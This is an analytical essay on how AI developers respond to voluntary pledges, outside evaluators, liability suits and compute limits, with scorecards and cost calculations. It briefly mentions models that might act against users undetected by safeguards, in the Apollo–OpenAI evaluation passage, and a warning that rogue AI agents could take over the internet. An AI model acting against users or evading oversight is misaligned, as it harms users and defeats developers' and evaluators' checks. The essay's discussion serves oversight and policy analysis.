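| Commitment (score in %) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | All 16 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
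| Public reporting | 71 | 100 | 86 | 71 | 86 | 71 | 64 |
| Research on societal risks | 75 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 55 |
| Information sharing | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 53 |
| Red-teaming | 100 | 100 | 67 | 33 | 33 | 67 | 35 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 67 | 0 | 67 | 67 | 33 | 67 | 35 |
| Rewards for outside reports | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 |
| Security of model weights | 67 | 67 | 33 | 67 | 33 | 0 | 23 |
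| All 30 indicators | 83 | 80 | 77 | 73 | 67 | 67 | 53 |

At first sight this supports the prediction that firms keep the cheap promises and neglect the expensive ones. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them, while ten scored zero for protecting model weights. (The paper's summary says eleven, and gives an average of 17 per cent instead of 23, because it counts Palantir as zero where the detailed scores give it full marks.)

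Some of the pattern comes from the scoring. Eight of the companies got full marks for watermarking because they made no audio or image models. Every company also got a point for belonging to a government-run consortium. The low security scores are hard to interpret because a company with good security may prefer not to describe it. Meta also had less to protect, since it was publishing the weights of its main models at the time.

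Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept its word. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the child protection point for its partnership with the charity Thorn, although Wang and colleagues pointed out that the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

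A high score is also weak evidence that the pledge changed a company's behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic were already red-teaming their models before July 2023 and would presumably have continued without the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommended that future signatories report what they changed because of a pledge, which would give forecasters the baseline this record lacks.

### Membership, size and date of signing

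The six Forum members scored at least 66 per cent, with a mean of 74.4 and a standard deviation of 6.9. The other ten companies had a mean of 40.7 and a standard deviation of 11.4, and the highest scorer among them, IBM, got 53. A forecaster would like to know whether joining the Forum makes a company keep its promises or the companies that joined would have kept them anyway.

A small part of the gap comes from the rubric itself. One indicator is membership in a forum that shares information about risks, and companies earned credit for it largely by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum. Dropping that indicator narrows the gap from about 34 percentage points to about 32.

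The date of signing is difficult to separate from membership, because all six members signed in July 2023. The companies that signed that month averaged 69 per cent, against 45 for those that signed in September. Inflection, the only non-member to sign in July, scored 37, which is below the September average. This suggests that signing early is not enough for a high score, but Inflection is an unusual case because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024, leaving few people to publish anything. Extra time probably explains little of the gap between the July and September groups, because even the September group had 15 months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspected that the July group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

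Company size explains even less. Apple and Nvidia are among the largest companies in the world, but Apple scored 13 per cent and Nvidia 50 per cent, though Apple had only five months after signing. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are much smaller, had the two highest scores.

A company's type of business seems a better explanation. The six members all train large general-purpose models, and the commitments were written with such companies in mind. Several of the others mainly build products on top of models, so membership may mostly indicate that a company is a frontier developer. The Forum could still have some effect, because it publishes technical reports to help members meet voluntary commitments. Amazon and Meta joined ten months after the four founders and have the lowest scores of the six. This would fit either a gradual benefit from membership or a tendency for less committed companies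 to join late. Scoring those two companies on their documents from before and after they joined would be a better test.

The members' average of 74 per cent is a better starting point for forecasting a frontier developer than the overall average, which is lowered by companies of a different kind. The members' totals are also fairly close together, so "unevenly" applies more to how each firm treats different promises than to differences between firms. Microsoft, for example, scored 100 per cent for rewarding outside reports and 33 per cent for red-teaming.

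Later comparisons rank the firms in a similar order. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic's written framework the highest score, 34 per cent, and Cohere's the lowest, 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, a panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed. The agreement is less impressive because all three exercises reward companies for publishing documents.

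The index also provides a check on another pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The central promise was a safety framework, but signing was a poor predictor of what three of the signatories, Zhipu, Mistral and xAI, did afterward. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute reported that Zhipu had published no framework, and it was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. xAI did publish a framework, but the institute found no procedure in it that linked a breached danger threshold to a decision about releasing the model.

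### What firms do when outsiders find a problem

Outside evaluation could provide evidence about a company's practice that its own documents do not, but there is little of it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, and found that 68 per cent were internal. In some cases, developers also fund the outside evaluators who help assess them.

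In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues studied what happens after an outsider finds a problem. They collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could pose a safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own frameworks. The researchers judged that 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk.

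For 154 of those 179 findings, or 86 per cent, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response on the public record. They counted a response only if the company documented a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

A company could fail that test after fixing the problem if it didn't announce the fix, or if it described a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator. Companies have reasons to say little, since describing a fix can help attackers and acknowledging the fault can help someone suing them. If an evaluator warns a company before publishing, the company may also have time to fix the fault before the finding is public.

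The researchers found a documented response to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14 per cent, but the true response rate could be much higher. It would be 28 per cent if companies publicly credited the evaluator for half the problems they fixed, and 70 per cent if they did so for only a fifth. These crediting rates are hypothetical, and nobody outside the companies knows the real one. The lack of documented responses is still some evidence that the companies did not act, because they usually have an interest in advertising safety improvements.

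The 86 per cent figure also pools all the developers. Evaluators probably test some companies' models far more than others', so the figure may mostly describe those companies. To make a forecast about a single firm, a forecaster would need that firm's own count. The pooled figure works better as a base rate for a narrow question about developers in general, such as whether a company will publicly attribute a fix to a particular outside finding, which companies usually do not do. Companies also face little pressure to respond. According to the Belfer Center study, policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

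### From weaker pause pledges to calls for a slower pace

Developers' behavior in the first half of 2026 mostly matched the second prediction. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February. By the summer, the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own as their models approached danger thresholds. The institute's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

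Yet some of the same companies were already speaking in favour of a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI had announced within days of each other that they endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted how conditional these statements were. A pause would require several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to go first, and none explained what would start or end a pause. Whether the prediction had already failed by July depends on whether such conditional statements count as endorsing a slowdown.

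The ambiguity largely disappeared on Saturday 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that developers needed to control the speed of their work and warned that rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet within as little as six months. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Hassabis said that the direction was right but the details needed work.

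The prediction that no leading developer will endorse slowing down while rivals race is therefore false as a claim about what firms say. When Amodei published the essay, Chinese developers had not joined in, and the American firms were still competing with one another.

The four endorsements should not count as four independent exceptions, because only Amodei spoke without knowing how the others would respond. After his essay appeared, a rival that stayed silent risked looking reckless at a time when the Hugging Face break-in had made many people anxious about AI. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a compulsory pause. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that Anthropic,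 Google and OpenAI had already been discussing a joint standards body before that week, prompted by Hassabis's proposal in July.

Amodei also wrote in the essay that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, or the Chinese projects would overtake them. The prediction was based on similar reasoning, that fear of being overtaken would stop a company from endorsing any slowdown. Amodei still endorsed a slowdown, but this fear limited its size.

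There is much less sign of a change in practice. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show their statements were a bid for regulation that favoured them. Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That may be costly for OpenAI's investors, but delaying a listing does not slow the training of models. The closest any company came to slowing down on its own was OpenAI's two-week training pause in August, which followed a specific security failure and came before the endorsements. A narrower prediction, that no leading developer will slow its research for long unless rivals do the same, has held so far.

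Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI but not Microsoft or Amazon, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They pledged, among other things, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Its deadlines followed in December, so it is too early to count which companies meet them. An antitrust suit over the slowdown also now gives companies a reason to be careful about what they promise jointly.

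The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, attracted a different set of companies. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that ten companies and six countries signed it, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Microsoft signed this time, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google and Meta did not.

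The Paris Call requires about as little as a pledge can, so a forecaster who assumed that firms sign any undemanding pledge would have expected Google and Meta to sign it, but neither did. The forecaster might have expected Meta to stay out because it had refused the European code, but Google had signed that code. Microsoft also stayed out of the Paris Call, even though its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had publicly backed a stronger measure, having outside evaluators work inside AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only two of these firms known to have signed every pledge discussed here, so it is reasonable to forecast that they will sign the next one, but not that the others will.

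### Promises of embedded evaluators

In September Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. This promise is easier to check than a promise of a slower pace. Developers had already given outsiders substantial but more limited access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

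Amodei promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team that would verify whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how models were trained and how the finished models behaved (Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. Altman made a similar promise the same day, also using the phrase "employee-like access".

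More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations soon proposed a standard for such arrangements in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The standard would require that evaluators control their own reports, have no other significant business with the company, and be safe from retaliation. They would also have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. The company could remove material only to protect critical interests such as security, intellectual property and privacy.

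| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 13 November 2026 |
| Team and length | Six people; promised as ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like", in Anthropic's words; company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems; approved staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests and past transcripts |
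| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions; remarks by staff need its confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Reports | First one published on 5 November 2026 | Two planned | One planned |

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access, and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. METR published its first report less than eight weeks after Amodei's essay. The report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, an uncomfortable subject for a company that had just called for a slower pace.

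The report gave outsiders limited information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

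These redactions may be consistent with Amodei's proposal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the proposed limits would let a developer remove material that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to others or a security risk, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Most evidence about how fast a company is working can count as "commercially sensitive", and anyone checking whether the company had slowed down would need that evidence.

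Critics have also questioned the evaluators' independence. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic, no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw, and close social ties, which METR has acknowledged, to people at AI companies. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. The concern about Accenture is different, because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Spending that much would make the promise costly, but it would also tie Accenture more closely to Anthropic.

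OpenAI moved more slowly and offered less. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company published seven principles for outside assessors ten days after Altman's promise, including time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observed that this makes Goodfire more like a contractor than a check on the company.

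Transluce, one of the assessors, said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the arrangement differed from Altman's promise and that its access was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests, and it had to approve the Transluce staff taking part. The terms do include some real protections. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will publish which requests the company refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

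Other researchers were more critical. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

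NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply. The company said that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluation, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list. There was indeed no settled standard, but Altman had promised "employee-like access" without one, so the reply explains why OpenAI started small better than why it promised so much.

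The dispute was still unresolved in early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from establishing whether OpenAI's models might act against users and whether the company's safeguards would detect it.

Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise but had plausibly met the White House accord, which required only a partnership with independent evaluators. A forecast that OpenAI would "keep its pledge on outside evaluation" could therefore be right or wrong depending on which pledge it meant. The agreements went beyond what the law required, so a forecast that OpenAI would do nothing would also have been wrong.

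This part of the record supports only half of the first prediction. As predicted, Anthropic and OpenAI have kept similar promises to different degrees. But giving outsiders access to unreleased models and training records is a demanding commitment, and both companies made it before any law or accord called for it. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI are harder to judge because Hassabis and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay in general terms and made fewer commitments that anyone could hold them to.

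OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027. A forecaster could use it to test a prediction about whether, by 30 June 2027, at least one outside team will be able to speak to any OpenAI employee without the company's prior approval. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and Transluce has promised to do the same. The forecaster should therefore be able to check the answer even if OpenAI does not announce it.

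## Predicting responses to liability

Under liability, a developer chooses its own precautions and pays afterwards if its model harms someone, whereas a safety law or pledge sets out in advance what it is supposed to do. The usual prediction is that the prospect of paying will make developers careful. The economic argument for this is precise, but its assumptions fit some developers much better than others.

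### The standard prediction in figures

Suppose a developer must pay for all the harm its models cause. Each year it bears the cost of its precautions and the damages it can expect to pay, which are the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm. More care is worth buying as long as it saves more in expected damages than it costs. If x is spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care and H the harm, the firm minimises

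x + p(x)H

and stops where −p′(x)H = 1, the point at which another dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of expected damages. Because the damages equal the harm, this is also the best level of care for society. A negligence rule gives the firm reason to meet the court's standard of care and stop there.

Suppose extra care would cost $500 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A firm that can pay the full damages expects to pay $2 billion a year without the extra care and $1 billion with it. The care saves $1 billion, so the firm buys it. A firm with $20 billion in assets can't pay more than that, so the care cuts its expected damages only from $400 million to $200 million, which is less than the care costs. With these figures, a firm needs more than $50 billion at stake before the care is worth buying.

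A firm worth $20 billion is judgment-proof against a disaster that causes more damage than that, but it has the normal incentive to prevent a $10 billion accident, because it could pay for one. Any prediction about how judgment-proof firms will behave therefore depends on the amount of damages. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, used $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, and compared it with developers' finances in mid-2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid that much, while Mistral and Cohere probably could not. It was doubtful that OpenAI and Anthropic could, because they would have needed to raise money from investors straight after a disaster. xAI seemed more likely to be able to pay, because of its supercomputer and Elon Musk's wealth.

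Some of those finances have changed a lot. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 alone, and xAI now belongs to SpaceX. A $20 billion judgment is now less likely to bankrupt either of them, but a $100 billion one might. A start-up's valuation is a poor guide to what it could pay, because the disaster that led to the claim would lower that valuation.

Owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its assets, which can restore some of their incentive to take care. If the owners of the $20 billion firm also expected future profits worth $40 billion, they would have $60 billion to lose. The extra care would then save them $600 million, and they should buy it. But if the spending also raised the yearly chance that the firm would run out of money by half a percentage point, it would cost the owners another $300 million, and the care would no longer be worthwhile. Trout draws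 on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which firms that mainly fear lawsuits can take too much care, and firms that mainly fear commercial failure take too little.

### What else changes the incentive

Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, used to treat insolvency as the main problem but now thinks other distortions matter more. This is partly because Trout expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. That is only an intuition, but the simple model leaves out most of what the two men seem to care about.

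It leaves out competition. A developer that stops its chatbot from inventing facts wins customers, so rivalry encourages such safety work. Preventing a rare disaster that would mostly hurt strangers wins few customers, and the same money could pay for a better model. As evidence that developers neglect safety, Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team on controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey measured researchers' opinions, not company spending. Competitive pressure should be strongest on companies that need fast growth to keep their investors. Alphabet and Meta can pay for safety work out of advertising revenue, although their leaders may race anyway if they think the winner will shape the future.

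Rivals can also copy safety research without paying for it. This discourages every developer from doing such research, but a large developer can spread the cost over more sales.

A firm that expects a government rescue has less to lose, much like a firm with limited assets. This expectation is probably strongest at companies whose services the government could not easily replace, such as the big cloud providers, and weakest at small developers. A rescue is uncertain, though, because the government might respond to a disaster with a crackdown instead. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010, the companies responsible relied on the US government's emergency response, but Trout found little evidence that they avoided the costs.

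Managers' short horizons matter most at companies run by hired executives, who may hold a post for a few years and answer for quarterly results. They can easily neglect an accident that is unlikely to happen before they leave. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, has less reason to think short-term. But founders tend to be more optimistic and more willing to take risks than other people, and the founder most willing to race may also underestimate the danger most.

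A disaster at one developer could damage the reputation of all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident did for American nuclear power in 1979. The careless firm would bear only part of that damage, so it has too little reason to prevent it. Every developer has this problem, but one that sells little besides AI, such as Anthropic, has more to lose than Alphabet. Nuclear operators responded to the problem by setting up an institute to inspect and grade one another's plants, but only after the accident. Less helpfully, when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and damaging information about both companies began to come out, the same shared interest led other plant owners to press them to settle.

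Insurance is the usual remedy for judgment-proof firms, because premiums that depend on risk make a firm pay for a possible disaster in advance. But premiums alone may not make a firm take enough care. If the $20 billion firm bought another $20 billion of cover, the extra care would save it $200 million in premiums and $200 million in its own expected losses, which is still less than the $500 million the care costs. The insurer would have to change the firm's behaviour in other ways, for example by inspecting it, refusing cover or paying for safety research.

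Insurers do not always push their clients to reduce harm. Existing policies almost always exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which include much of what people fear from AI. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hide damaging information, which reduces their clients' liability but not the harm. The biggest developers can also avoid outside scrutiny altogether by insuring themselves through a subsidiary, which small developers cannot do.

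Trout therefore proposes that a few leading developers be required to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, preferably from an insurer they own jointly. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge premiums of 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured for policies of a few hundred million dollars, and probably not to offer much more than $500 million of cover unless governments intervene.

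### Suits over harm to users

Most of the legal claims that show how AI companies respond to liability concern chatbots and their users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a smaller company that lets people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought the first known suit against OpenAI over a death. Dozens of private suits against OpenAI have followed. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue the company, and eight more states sued on 14 October, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That week Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three further suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

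A forecaster should not count the eight state suits as eight separate tests of OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states had coordinated, shared lawyers and used long identical passages.

Both companies changed their products during these years, but the timing rarely points to the suits alone.

| Change | Date | Nearest suit | Other possible cause |
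|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI tightened protections for minors | October 2024 | Garcia's, the same week | It said it had been adding protections for six months |
| Character.AI launched a separate model for teenagers | December 2024 | Texas families', days earlier | It must have begun the work before that suit |
| OpenAI added reminders to take a break | Early August 2025 | Raine's, about three weeks later | The change came first |
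| OpenAI added parental controls | September 2025 | Raine's, the month before | A federal inquiry into chatbots and children |
| Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s | November 2025 | Several still pending | A new California law and questions from regulators |
| OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Florida's, two months earlier | OpenAI had announced plans for a teenage version in September 2025 |

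The parental controls are the strongest evidence that the Raine suit had an effect. OpenAI announced them the day the suit was filed and a week later gave a date for their release, before the Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry. But the suit may only have sped up existing plans. It also brought the death to national attention, and OpenAI might have responded the same way to a newspaper investigation, without any claim for damages.

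The evidence has been harder to interpret since January 2026, when California began requiring operators of companion chatbots to regularly remind users they know are minors to take a break, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. A company that adds such features now may simply be obeying that law.

OpenAI also changed its product before it knew whether it would have to pay, so the threat of damages, bad publicity or both was apparently enough to prompt the change. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with several families in January 2026. In the San Francisco cases against OpenAI, families still did not know late in the year whether the law could hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

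These cases don't justify expecting companies to respond as quickly to catastrophic risks. The people harmed were the companies' own users, and a company has commercial reasons to keep its users and their parents from leaving. The victims of a catastrophe, such as patients in a hospital that loses power in a cyberattack, may never have been customers of the developer whose model carried out the attack.

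### Copyright claims

Copyright suits are a clearer test of how developers respond to large liabilities. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). A judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The class covered nearly half a million books, and the law allows up to $150,000 for each one that a company copies wilfully, so damages could in theory have exceeded $70 billion. Anthropic removed that risk by paying about $3,000 a book.

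The threat of liability seems to have changed Anthropic's conduct before anyone sued it. According to the judge's ruling, the company became wary of pirated books for legal reasons and, in 2024, began buying and scanning printed ones. Authors sued that August, so someone who looked only for changes made after the suit would miss this one. The effect was incomplete, though. Anthropic kept the pirated files and agreed to destroy them only in the settlement.

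Other developers continued to litigate. Meta defeated a group of authors in June 2025, although the judge warned that such copying would often be illegal. OpenAI and Microsoft were still defending a combined set of suits in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

Anthropic probably settled more because of its legal position than because of its character. It had lost a ruling on the pirated copies and faced a large certified class, while Meta faced 13 authors and won. During the same period, Anthropic also contested a suit by music publishers over song lyrics. Forecasters would do better to consider whether a company has just lost an important ruling than to rely on its general willingness to settle.

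### Positions on liability bills

Developers have disagreed about liability itself. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic sought amendments to it. One amendment would have dropped most enforcement before harm occurred and instead held companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. The quality of a company's safety plan would have counted for or against it in court.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed again in April 2026, when OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have protected a developer from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage, provided that the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

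Finances do not explain this well. A company that could lose everything in one judgment should want protection, and in 2026 that was at least as true of Anthropic as of OpenAI. Anthropic's positions on the two bills are consistent with each other, but two bills are a small sample and provide no evidence about Google, Meta or Microsoft. OpenAI's answer to the eight states suggests that it objects to being singled out as well as to being liable. In the statement that Newsroom America carried, it asked for policies covering "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

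*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a different kind of bill, which would let developers choose whether to be overseen by private bodies licensed by the government. Participants that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims (suits for damages over injury or loss) when customers misused their models. The scheme would also test the deterrence model, under which companies that fear lawsuits should join. A firm that could never pay a large judgment would gain less from the protection and might stay out, even though its care most needs checking.

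### Two suits that pull in opposite directions

On 18 September 2026, six days after the leaders of four developers endorsed a slower pace, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and federal antitrust law triples any damages.

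On 12 November four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop the same four companies and Meta from developing or deploying new models. The groups allege that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They also say they have had to divert money from other work to deal with the dangers.

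Four developers therefore face one claim for slowing down together and another for not stopping. They could in principle avoid both. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so a company that slows down alone runs little risk under it, but this option also puts the company at the greatest competitive disadvantage. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Together, the suits give developers a reason to coordinate through the government instead of directly with one another.

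Anthropic and OpenAI had already judged the antitrust risk differently. In the essay that prompted the suit, Amodei wrote that a narrow government waiver for certain conversations about safety would help. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. Eleven days after the subscribers sued, both companies signed the White House accord. Signing it fits a move towards coordination through government, but is weak evidence that the suit caused that move, because the talks about a joint standards body had begun before the suit.

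The November suit also falls outside the deterrence model. California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs ask for a court order or the return of money, but not for damages. A developer ordered to stop cannot choose to pay and continue, and the order would bind a company with $20 billion as firmly as one with $500 billion. It would be a drastic remedy, and the groups first have to persuade a judge to grant it. Until a judge rules on either suit, the suits probably mainly affect what company lawyers let executives say and sign.

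### Is liability a poor tool for this industry?

Critics have good reasons to doubt that liability can control the worst risks from AI. Courts act after the harm, the largest harms could exceed what any developer could pay, and a disaster that killed most people would leave nobody to sue. Victims may be unable to prove which developer was responsible when many AI agents have interacted. Under a negligence rule, courts often compare a company with others in its industry, which gives every firm a reason to keep standards low. Ball argues that liability has shortcomings as a way to govern AI while the technology is changing so fast, but does not reject it outright.

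Defenders reply that most of these are arguments for changing the liability rules and adding insurance. Under strict liability, a company gains nothing in court from weak industry standards. Evidence from environmental law also supports the basic model. According to Trout, studies of polluting industries have found that firms take less care when they could not pay for the damage, and that requiring insurance can help. Insurance seems to reduce harm mainly from large accidents such as oil spills. For frequent, minor pollution, it has had little benefit and has sometimes made firms less careful. Insurance may therefore also help prevent AI catastrophes, although insurers understand the risks of storing oil much better than those of frontier models.

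Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, has suggested a way for liability to deter disasters too large for a developer to pay for. Courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident showed that the developer had risked a much bigger one. Suppose the weakness behind the $100 billion disaster also has a 20 per cent chance each year of causing a smaller accident, and the $500 million of care cuts that chance to 10 per cent. If courts added $10 billion in punitive damages each time, the care would save the firm $1 billion a year in expected payments. Full liability for the disaster would create the same incentive, but a firm with $20 billion could pay the punitive damages in full.

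This works only if smaller accidents happen and the same precautions prevent both them and the disaster. Courts would also have to estimate the harm from a disaster that never happened. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so an accident that caused $50 million of harm would normally allow punitive damages of less than $500 million, a twentieth of the amount needed in the example.

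## Predicting responses to limits on compute

A limit on compute restricts something a developer needs in order to build, whereas liability lets it build what it likes and pay for the harm later. People usually predict that developers who cannot get more compute will learn to do more with what they have. They also expect developers to move work abroad, stock up on chips early or argue about how regulators count compute. A developer's response should depend on exactly what the rule limits.

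### Thresholds, caps and chip restrictions

A threshold, like those in the European and Californian laws, imposes duties on a company that trains a model with more than a set amount of compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) explains that thresholds appeal to regulators because compute roughly tracks capability, a company can estimate it before training, and frontier training costs so much that a high threshold spares small firms and universities. A cap would forbid training beyond the set amount. A chip restriction limits who may buy or rent the hardware.

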